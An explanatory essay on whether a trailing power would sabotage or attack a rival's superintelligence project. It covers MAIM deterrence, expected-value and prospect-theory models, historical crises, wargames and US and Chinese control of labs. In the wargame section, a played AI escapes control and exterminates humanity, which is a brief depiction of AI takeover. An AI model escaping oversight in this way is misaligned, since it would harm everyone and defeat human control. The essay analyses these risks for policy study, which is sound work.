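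Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If they do, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three figures gives about 25%, and the rest of the probability divides as follows:

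| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China delays American AI, but the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China delays American AI, and the United States backs down | 25% |

These are one analyst's judgements, and the premises affect each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Suppose China can predict the US response, and the probability that it mounts an effective attack is 80% if the United States would back down and 30% if it would not. The average chance of an effective attack is still 60%, but the chance that the United States backs down rises to 34%, and the chance of a confrontation falls to 8%. A standoff therefore depends heavily on how well each government can predict what the other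 will do.

### When is it time to act?

For MAIM to work, Beijing has to recognise the danger in time to act. Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI closely, but he thinks China could still miss the danger for two reasons. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so China might be working on other designs when the American approach succeeds. Spies can also report what a model does without knowing how it will affect the balance of power. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to respond.

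Even a well-informed government would need to know when to attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticised MAIM on this point among others. As Mazarr restates their case, intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event.

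If f = 0.5, L = 1 and K = 0.3, the attack condition f × r × L > K means that the trailing power attacks once it thinks the leader's chance of dominating (r) is above 60%. If each new data centre raises that chance by two percentage points, no single data centre looks worth a war. The trailing power also couldn't tell which one pushed the chance above 60% if its estimate could be wrong by ten points either way.

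Delaney collects two replies to this objection, partly from Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's answer to the critics. One is that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably behave more aggressively if it were sure that no NATO country would do so. The comparison is weak, because radar can detect an aircraft crossing a border, whereas much of a rival's AI progress is hidden.

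The other reply is that sabotage can itself show what the trailing power won't tolerate. If a cyberattack halts a training run, Washington learns that Beijing objects to that run, with much less harm than a missile strike would cause. This reply is more convincing, but it works only if Washington knows who attacked and why, so a saboteur that hides its identity to avoid retaliation also fails to warn Washington.

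Rehman and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that a state could prevent its rival's attack by reaching superintelligence first. The threat of sabotage might therefore encourage the leader to hurry and to hide its work, the opposite of what MAIM is meant to do.

Mazarr also doubts there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce tangible advantages. If so, the lack of a threshold matters less, because the trailing power can catch up or adapt instead of attacking.

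### What would it take to stop a project?

The critics and defenders of MAIM also disagree about whether an attack could work. Mazarr says neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Delaney's survey includes the counterargument that AI computing is currently very centralised, so it is relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Both could be right, because an attacker might delay one project by disabling a few important sites while leaving most of the country's AI industry intact.

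During a war in March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf with missiles, and TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* says the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes show that missiles can disable a data centre, but they are weak evidence of whether one nuclear power would attack another's data centres, because Iran has no nuclear weapons and the buildings were not on American soil.

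Dispersal makes a project harder to stop. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, and each site could continue the project alone. The attacker must then disable them all:

| Number of sites | Chance of disabling all (f) | f × r × L, with r = 0.8 and L = 1 | Attack if K = 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.64 | Yes |
| 3 | 51% | 0.41 | Yes |
| 4 | 41% | 0.33 | Yes |
| 5 | 33% | 0.26 | No |

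The fifth site prevents the attack, provided the sites fail independently. If there were a 20% chance that a shared weakness, such as common software or a common power supply, would let the attacker disable all five at once, f would rise from 33% to 46% and an attack would again be worthwhile.

Copies of the model also limit the damage. The model that China steals in *AI 2027* takes up 3 terabytes, so its developer could easily keep copies in several places. An attack on a data centre would then destroy chips and electrical equipment but not the model, and would delay the leader only until it found or built replacements.

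The delay an attack causes has to be compared with the lead. If the United States is seven months ahead, as Pimpale estimates, and an attack stops its progress for six months, it is still a month ahead. This assumes that China advances as fast as the United States did. If a shortage of chips keeps China to half that pace, even a year's delay leaves China a month behind. The attack could still succeed if the two governments used the delay to negotiate.

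Without a deal, China would have to keep attacking. If each successful attack delayed the project by six months, China would need four successes in a row to delay it by two years. If each attack had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all four succeeding would be 41%. Every attempt would also risk retaliation.

Some sabotage would be harder to recover from. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with American models, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust its own AI for military use. Extra copies would not help, because a copy of a compromised model has the same flaw. A false claim would take almost no effort, but it would stop working once American researchers could check their models thoroughly.

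The leader could make an attack harder by moving its work to underground data centres or spreading training across many sites. This would take time and money, and a rival that saw the move begin would know that f, its chance of a successful attack, was falling. With r = 0.7, L = 1 and K = 0.3, the rival would attack at f = 0.5 but not at f = 0.3. Starting the move could therefore provoke an attack that the finished defences would have deterred.

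### Would fear of retaliation hold it back?

An attack on American soil would risk nuclear war, and nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct conflict. Delaney points out that data centres also support the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as more hostile than China intended. States already use cyberattacks against each other, but missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects would break sharply with existing norms.

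Defenders of MAIM can reply that a government would risk a great deal to stay independent. Strategic norms can also change quickly, and Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. If the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, strikes on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish.

The choice of weapon changes both f and K. The following values are invented, with r = 0.8 and L = 1:

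| Type of attack | f | K | Expected gain (f × r × L − K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Covert physical sabotage | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Missile strikes | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.12 |

Covert sabotage is the best choice here, although it fails more than half the time. If a war over Taiwan had already begun, China would suffer many of the consequences of launching missile strikes anyway. If K for missile strikes fell to 0.35, their expected gain would be 0.13, and they would become the best choice. Deterrence that holds in peacetime could therefore fail during a crisis that began over something else.

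The outcome then depends on how the United States responds. Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, which favours a settlement. But hawks could present compromise as weakness, and the US government might not believe Chinese threats, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. China would have a better chance of a settlement if it offered to limit its own AI as well.

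### Should AI projects stay vulnerable?

Supporters and critics of MAIM give opposite advice about security. Delaney lists measures that would make MAIM work better. One is to build data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. Another is to avoid the highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states, so that rivals could see what a project was doing and disable it by cyberattack rather than with missiles. But weaker security would also make models easier to steal, and the thief might not be a government that wanted a standoff.

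Mazarr wants data centres to be dispersed, concealed and well defended. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on each side having a secure second strike. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines this protection with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience and does not try to restrict AI progress.

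Protection from sabotage or attack does not by itself stop the leader from dominating. This matters little if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. But if takeoff is fast and decisive, a well-protected leader can finish its project undisturbed, with only its promises for the trailing power to rely on.

Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how one values the possible outcomes. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a negotiated slowdown with a future shared between the two powers, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not interrupt. Suppose an American official values safe American dominance at 1, a safe shared future at 0.8, and both nuclear war and uncontrolled superintelligence at 0. If a slowdown raises the chance of a safe superintelligence from 50% to 80%, it is worth 0.64, compared with 0.5 for the race. MAIM is better than the race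 if its risk of nuclear war is below 22%. If the race had a 60% chance of ending safely, the acceptable risk would fall to 6%.

### When would a state start a preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study preventive attacks in general. They published their final version with RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its four main variables, which correspond closely to the attack condition:

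- The expected shift in the balance of power determines L and much of r.
- The effectiveness of the available attacks is f.
- The cost of those attacks is K.
- The belief that conflict is inevitable raises the expected harm from waiting, because the rival seems likely to fight or make extreme demands once it is stronger.

A trailing power is most likely to attack if its leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger grows if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's advantage to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the trailing power may feel it has time to catch up.

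Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. This conflicts with Delaney's estimates less than it seems to, because his second premise includes cyberattacks that the two governments might not call war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (the Spanish listing of the paper) draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, and finds that uncertainty about AGI could either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage an attack.

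Burdette and Demelash also find that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the leader may be the more likely attacker. The attack condition may explain why. A trailing power that doubts whether AGI is near might put r and f at 0.5 each. With L = 1, the left side is 0.25, below a K of 0.3, so it does not attack. A state that already has AGI knows that AGI works and can use it to plan the attack. It might put r, now the chance that its rival catches up, at 0.9 and f at 0.7. Even if losing its monopoly would be only half as bad for it as being dominated (L = 0.5), the left side is about 0.32, so it attacks.

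Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the more seriously politicians take AGI, the more tempted they may be to attack a rival that is close to building it, so informing them about AGI could make an attack more likely. RAND proposes dispersing and strengthening data centres so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites, which would make attacks less effective and more expensive.

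### An American study of how to stop China

The same reasoning applies if China moves ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers how the United States might respond. According to TechRadar, lead author Jacob Stokes discusses sabotage and cyberattacks on a leading state's AGI, and calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

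None of the nine recommendations on CNAS's own page calls for strikes, although TechRadar's headline said Stokes wanted to bomb Chinese data centres. The recommendations include a scenario exercise to test "when and how" the government might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first, and diplomatic channels with allies and China. Stokes does want officials to take military options seriously. He told an online event in September that agencies should work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures.

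The study also weakens the case for a strike. It argues, as Fearon does, that AGI might not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power.

Chinese media reacted angrily. Global Times, a state newspaper, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that ideas from CNAS could become official policy because the think tank has ties to Washington. It also noted that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The news site Guancha said the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking Chinese infrastructure and pushed technological competition towards a hot war.

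These reactions came from the press, not the Chinese government, so they are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a strike. But they show how easily contingency planning can look like a threat. An exercise meant to test whether intervention would ever make sense could convince Chinese officials that Washington was preparing to attack, which would give them a reason to hide or harden their data centres.

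### One race, three endings

The attack condition shows when the trailing power would fight, but MAIM also depends on whether the leader would stop racing to avoid an attack. Let r = 0.8 and L = 1, and suppose each side loses K from an attack and the retaliation. The trailing power attacks a racing leader if K is below 0.8f. The leader values dominance at 1 and a standoff at 0.5, so it gains from racing under attack only if K is below 0.4(1 − f).

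If both conditions hold, the leader races and the trailing power attacks. If only the first holds, the leader stops and the result is a standoff. If the first does not hold, the leader can race without being attacked, which probably ends in dominance, or in loss of control if its AI is misaligned.

| Chance that an attack works (f) | Sabotage or war | Standoff | Leader races freely |
|---|---|---|---|
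| 0.1 | K below 0.08 | Never | K above 0.08 |
| 0.3 | K below 0.24 | Never | K above 0.24 |
| 0.5 | K below 0.20 | K from 0.20 to 0.40 | K above 0.40 |
| 0.7 | K below 0.12 | K from 0.12 to 0.56 | K above 0.56 |
| 0.9 | K below 0.04 | K from 0.04 to 0.72 | K above 0.72 |

With these values, a standoff is possible only if an attack has more than a one-in-three chance of working. At f = 0.5 and K = 0.3, the trailing power would attack if the leader raced, so a leader that foresees this holds back, as MAIM predicts. If hardening lowers f to 0.3, the threat is no longer credible and the leader races freely. If milder sabotage lowers K to 0.1 instead, the threat is credible but too weak to stop the leader, and the two sides fight.

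Whether a standoff occurs also depends on how much the leader values it. At f = 0.5, a leader that values a standoff at only 0.2 will race under attack whenever K is below 0.32. A standoff then occurs only when K is between 0.32 and 0.40, instead of between 0.20 and 0.40.

The fights in the table do little damage, because each side knows how much damage a fight would do and avoids the more destructive ones. They would look more like a long exchange of cyberattacks than a great-power war. A much worse war could start by mistake. If f is 0.5 and K is 0.35, the trailing power would attack, but a leader that thinks K is 0.45 would assume the threat is a bluff and carry on racing. The trailing power would then attack, and both would suffer losses that either would have given up the race to avoid.

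## Which leaders would risk a war?

The attack condition, f × r × L > K, compares average losses. It therefore assumes a risk-neutral leader, one who is indifferent between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. A risk-averse leader would accept the certain loss, and a risk-acceptant one would gamble. Two leaders with the same intelligence reports, weapons and interests could therefore make different decisions about the same war.

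Observers can easily mistake a leader's belief about the odds for an attitude to risk. A leader who thinks an attack is 80% likely to work may look reckless to an adviser who puts the chance at 30%, even if the leader is the more cautious of the two. In the exercise run by Predd and colleagues, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to AGI. A participant who urged drastic action might have been cautious but believed there was very little time.

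A leader may also have a personal stake that differs from the country's. Suppose defeat in the race is certain (r = 1), an attack has a 30% chance of working, L = 1 and K = 0.4. The left side of the condition is 0.30, so attacking is not worthwhile for the country. But a ruler who expects to be overthrown and killed if a rival dominates the country might add 0.5 to L. The left side then rises to 0.45, so the ruler attacks, even with the same tolerance for risk. This assumes that a failed attack would not make the ruler's own fate worse. *Leaders and International Conflict* (Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, 2011) finds that leaders who fear removal by force are more likely to start international conflicts, while those who expect to leave office in the ordinary way are not.

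### Do declining powers start wars?

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) explains great-power wars without relying on leaders' personalities. Copeland argues that these wars are usually started by a dominant military power that expects to decline, such as Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared Russia's growth. Such a power goes to war if it thinks the decline will be deep and unavoidable. If it expects a milder decline, it tries something less dangerous, such as an arms build-up or a diplomatic confrontation. Where there are only two great powers, an equal or somewhat weaker state may also attack, because it has only one rival to defeat.

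A trailing power watching a fast takeoff would see the kind of decline that Copeland's theory links to war. But the theory also applies to the United States, the stronger military power, which would be in decline if China looked certain to overtake it in AI. That fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to attack to keep their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

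Historically, declining powers have been less aggressive than the theory suggests. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost ground sharply. In 11 to 15 of them, the state cut its commitments. The Soviet Union declined very deeply in the late 1980s and did not attack anyone to stop its decline. However, those states had years to adjust. Cutting commitments, such as a few overseas bases, would not save a government that expected to fall permanently behind within months.

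### Gambling to avoid a certain loss

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. They judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position. They usually choose the safer option when a gain is likely, but often gamble to avoid a likely loss.

Tversky and Kahneman published a fuller version with estimated numbers in 1992. In that version, a loss of x feels like −2.25 × x^0.88, and a probability p of a loss receives the weight

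w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

Suppose a leader can accept a certain loss of 50 or take a 60% chance of losing 100. The gamble is worse, with an average loss of 60. But according to the formulas, the certain loss feels like −70.4. A loss of 100 feels like −129.5, and the 60% chance of it has a weight of only 0.518, so the gamble feels like −67.1. The theory therefore predicts that the leader will gamble, and would still do so if the chance of losing 100 rose to about 64%.

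The figure of 2.25, which makes losses hurt more than equal gains please, has no effect here because both options contain only losses. The exponent of 0.88 makes the second 50 of a loss hurt less than the first 50, but by itself it would justify the gamble only up to a 54% chance of the larger loss. Most of the preference for the gamble comes from the probability weights, which make a 60% chance of a loss feel much less than 60% as bad as being certain of the same loss.

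Suppose a trailing power regards domination by its rival as a loss of 100, and domination is certain if it waits. An attack brings a loss of 40 whether or not it works, and has a 30% chance of preventing domination. The total loss from attacking is 40 if it works and 140 if it fails, or 110 on average, compared with 100 from waiting. A risk-neutral leader would attack only if the chance of success were above 40%. Under prospect theory, which gives the worst outcome the weight w(p) and the milder one the rest, a chance of about 26% is enough.

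Small changes to the example reverse the prediction:

| What the leader believes | Average loss (wait; attack) | How the loss feels (wait; attack) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat is certain; attack costs 40 and works 30% of the time | 100; 110 | 129; 126 | Attack |
| The same, but defeat is 95% likely | 95; 106.5 | 110; 123 | Wait |
| The same, with defeat certain, but the leader has already come to terms with it | 100; 110 | 0; 22 | Wait |
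| Defeat is 80% likely; attack costs 30 and works 50% of the time | 80; 70 | 87; 91 | Wait |

In the second row, a 5% chance of escape is enough to prevent the attack, because waiting is now also a gamble that might end in no loss. The fourth row uses the values from the first example of the attack condition, where a risk-neutral leader attacks. Prospect theory predicts that a leader facing those values waits, for the same reason. The theory therefore implies that trailing powers are dangerous when they see no chance of escape, not that they are more warlike in general. It also suggests that the leading power can make itself much safer by leaving its rival some real hope.

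It is hard to say how much hope is enough. In the 1979 version of the theory, people simplify a choice before they evaluate it, and may ignore a very small probability. A leader who rounds 95% up to certainty therefore acts like the leader in the first row and attacks.

### Where does a loss begin?

The third row shows the main difficulty in applying prospect theory to politics. The facts are the same as in the first row, but the leader now measures gains and losses from a future in which the country has already lost. A successful attack would count as a gain of 60 and a failed one as a further loss of 40. The 2.25 weight on losses does matter here, and the leader stays at peace.

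Outsiders can rarely observe a leader's reference point. It might be the present balance of power, an earlier one, or a goal the leader has promised to reach. A historian who infers the reference point from the leader's decision will almost always find that prospect theory fits, since nearly any gamble can be described as an attempt to avoid some loss.

The numbers come from 25 graduate students' choices about sums of money. The general pattern has broader support. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the original questions to about 4,100 people in 19 countries and found most of the same effects, though often weaker ones. But choices about losing money are a poor guide to what leaders would do when they could lose cities. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people may become much more cautious near a ruinous loss, such as one that would force them to sell their home. If nuclear war is that kind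 of loss, a desperate leader might order a risky cyberattack but still refuse to launch missiles. Governments also decide in groups, which may correct or strengthen one person's bias.

### Can a leader's past predict it?

*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, uses biographical data on more than 2,000 heads of state and government from 1875 to 2004. The leaders most likely to start military disputes had served in the armed forces without seeing combat. Former rebels were also more likely to use force. One explanation is that military service makes people more comfortable with force, but those who see combat also learn how much harm it does.

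These are averages over many disputes, most of them far smaller than a war between nuclear powers. A state that expects conflict may also prefer a former officer as its leader, in which case the danger explains both the leader's background and the dispute.

Xi Jinping could belong in the group with military service but no combat, depending on how his record is classified. He worked from 1979 to 1982 as a secretary to a senior defence official, and his official biography describes him as an officer in active service, although he did office work. Donald Trump attended a military boarding school and never served. Facts like these are a poor basis for predicting what either man would do about a rival's superintelligence.

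### Three decisions about a rival's rise

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the best historical match for the desperate trailing power. Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The Japanese navy's oil stocks would last about two years at most, and an American shipbuilding programme would soon leave its fleet far behind. In September the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, described something close to a choice between a certain loss and a gamble when he compared Japan to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might survive a dangerous one.

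Copeland's logic also explains the decision, since Japan's relative strength had peaked and was falling. A third explanation is that some Japanese leaders misjudged the odds, believing the United States would settle after a few early defeats. The reference point mattered too, because Japan's leaders treated Washington's demand that they withdraw from China as a loss, even though they had conquered much of that territory only since 1937. If they had seen withdrawal as giving back a recent gain, they might have accepted it more easily.

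In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had perhaps two weeks before the Soviet missiles in Cuba became fully operational. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy instead blockaded the island and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even, so the cautious option was still a large gamble. Mark Haas's *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001) argues that both Kennedy and Khrushchev ran great risks to avoid losses.

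Kennedy may have been more cautious than his generals, or he may have had different beliefs. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, told him he expected no Soviet reprisals if the United States attacked. A risk-averse person who agreed with LeMay could have recommended air strikes. The generals also knew less than they thought. The Soviets had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and those troops had tactical nuclear weapons.

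The United States held back from attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, though it was the stronger power, as William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000/01). Kennedy took the prospect of a Chinese bomb very seriously, and in 1963 his envoy in Moscow sounded out Khrushchev about acting together against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

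A president of ordinary caution could have made the same decision. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese nuclear arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power, which made L low. Johnson also had a personal reason to avoid a war, because the election was seven weeks away and he was campaigning as the candidate of restraint. His advisers might have recommended an attack if they had believed that the first Chinese test would lead to permanent Chinese dominance.

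Of the three governments, only Japan's started a war, and only Japan's leaders believed that waiting meant certain decline. Prospect theory predicts this, but so does an ordinary comparison of likely losses, because Japan also had the most to lose by waiting. Three well-known cases are not enough to tell which explanation is right. They do suggest that it matters whether a government still has another option, and a government in a race to superintelligence might not have one.

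### What players do in exercises

Exercises let researchers watch people make decisions that no government has yet faced. The largest published set comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games and nearly 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

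Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team divides its research effort among AI projects and chooses up to two policy actions without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Teams can act in secret, and governments can win by building up military power, cyber power or soft power, which is influence without force. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a final dice roll usually determines whether the system is safe.

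In "quite a few games", the bloc in second place attacked to stop the front-runner from finishing its AI. In a few, players used nuclear weapons. Players launched cyberattacks more often than military ones, apparently because they thought cyberattacks broke fewer norms. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason China moved against Taiwan, and those moves led to an invasion to seize its chip factories. Military conflict never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to rush to deploy their AI.

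Players were also willing to take risks with safety. In almost every game, facilitators offered teams the option to delay deployment, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it. This is striking because most groups included people who worked on AI or were training to.

The facilitators came away more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. They think the trailing power will feel justified in attacking if it sees the rival's AI as a threat to its existence, and that an agreement protecting each state's autonomy would greatly reduce this danger. This is consistent with the second row of the table above, where a small chance of escape keeps the trailing power from going to war.

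But the games are weak evidence of how real leaders would behave:

- The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the study. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and "quite a few" is not a number.
- Players lose nothing by starting a war. An attack in the final turn is especially cheap, because the game ends before anyone has to live with the consequences.
- Most players were American or European and felt less comfortable playing China. They portrayed Beijing as at least as careful about AI safety as Washington, which may say more about the players than about Beijing.
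- The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, although they now think that pace was more accurate than their forecasts.

The facilitator's judgement can also decide how dangerous a move is. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely. That higher risk was an assumption of the game, not a choice by the people playing China. The game ended without a war, but one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the AI escaped and exterminated humanity. TIME points out that the rules are based on the assumption that powerful AI is close and likely to be dangerous.

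RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game aimed more directly at preventive attack. RAND uses it to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND also uses it to examine how beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect strategy and tolerance for risk, so the game at least distinguishes the two. RAND describes the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they still need testing. An earlier RAND game, described in *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), covers a wider range of decisions that national leaders might face as they develop AGI and bring it into their societies.

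To measure attitudes to risk, researchers would have to tell the players of a game the odds and vary only what they stood to lose. If the same players attacked when defeat was certain but waited when it was 95% likely, that would support prospect theory. If players estimate the odds themselves, researchers cannot tell whether those who attack are willing to take a large risk or believe the risk is small.

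Two leaders who both want to avoid a war could still start one by misreading each other. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation he helped organise. The American team believed it was signalling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

Governments run such exercises too. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process in the White House Situation Room to prepare for AGI, in which officials played expected American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified. Those officials had better information than the players in Paris, and some would have advised the president in a real crisis.

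### What is known about Xi and Trump?

Analysts use Xi's and Trump's past decisions, speeches, biographies and the accounts of former aides to judge how much risk each would accept. Trump's decisions are mixed evidence. In June 2019 he called off an air strike on Iran shortly before it was due, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an American drone. In June 2025 he ordered the bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites. This was a preventive attack on a rival's technology, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attack is a poor guide to how he would treat China.

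Xi has built and armed artificial islands in the South China Sea, and in August 2022 his forces fired missiles around Taiwan after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House. He stopped short of war in both cases. In 2023 he told security officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios". Either a very cautious leader or one planning to fight could give that order.

Their personal stakes are somewhat clearer. The US constitution bars Trump from being elected again, and US presidents normally leave office safely. Xi removed the term limit on his presidency in 2018 and has no obvious successor, so he has no established way to leave power. If a humiliating defeat in AI threatened his rule, he might have more to lose personally than Trump would. But a failed war would threaten his rule too, and Chiozza and Goemans' findings are about leaders in general, so they may not apply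 to Xi.

It is harder to say what each man would count as a loss. Trump says the United States already leads, so he would probably see being overtaken as a loss and might gamble to prevent it. If Xi measures from China's present position behind the United States, catching up would be a gain, and prospect theory would predict more caution from Beijing than from Washington. But Xi has promised the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation by the middle of the century. If he measures from that goal, permanent second place in AI would be a loss, and both leaders would have a reason to gamble.

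## Does it matter whether states or companies control the labs?

A president who wants to avoid a war over AI may be unable to stop the project that is provoking it, because a private company runs the project. There are roughly four ways to divide control between companies and the state:

- Private labs under ordinary law: companies decide what to train and when to stop, and the government can act only if they break general laws, such as those against hacking.
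- Supervised labs: companies own and run the work, but the state can inspect it and forbid a dangerous step.
- Compulsory pooling: the state makes companies hand over their computing power to a single developer, which may still be a company.
- A national project: the state directs the research and decides how to use the results.

### Where the United States and China stand

In late 2026 the United States still mostly leaves AI labs in private hands under ordinary law. On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord is not a law, and it doesn't appoint a government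 auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies will develop standards among themselves. The same day, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

Other American steps have done little to compel the labs. In June, Trump ordered a scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, but it is also voluntary, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord,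 Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and their stated task is to keep America in the lead. Such a group could one day run a national project, but its announced role so far is to coordinate federal policy and the government's dealings with companies and the public.

The Chinese state supervises the country's AI labs. Since 2023, many Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. These rules don't cover research that a company keeps to itself, so they would not stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally. Beijing can also intervene without a specific rule. In November 2020, regulators halted a record share sale by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. In *AI 2027*, the state begins merging Chinese companies'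 research in mid-2026. There is no public sign that this has happened, and Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu still compete with one another. But Beijing could probably set up a national project faster than Washington could.

### Who can stop, and who can promise to stop?

A company can stop its own training run but not its competitors'. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on the alarm that followed an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own internal testing. According to experts, the labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

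Promising a pause to a foreign rival is harder still. Suppose Trump and Xi agreed that neither country would train a model above a certain size. The accord would not give Trump the power to enforce that limit, so he would have to find another legal power or ask the companies to comply. Xi would therefore have reason to doubt an American promise even if he thought Trump was sincere. If the labs were under binding supervision, the president could order them to stop, and in a national project he could instruct the people in charge. State control therefore makes a government better able to keep such a promise, although it doesn't make the government more willing to do so.

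### Security, computing power and alarm abroad

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares one project with several. A single project has fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it is a more tempting target, so attacks may come earlier and be more serious. It may also have so many staff and buildings that it is no easier to defend.

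Suppose three companies have equally good models, and a thief has an independent 30% chance of stealing each one. The chance of at least one theft is 66%. A single project would be safer even if its importance attracted a stronger attack with a 50% chance of success. But if the government required the three companies to improve their security and cut each risk to 15%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 39%, and the single project would no longer be safer.

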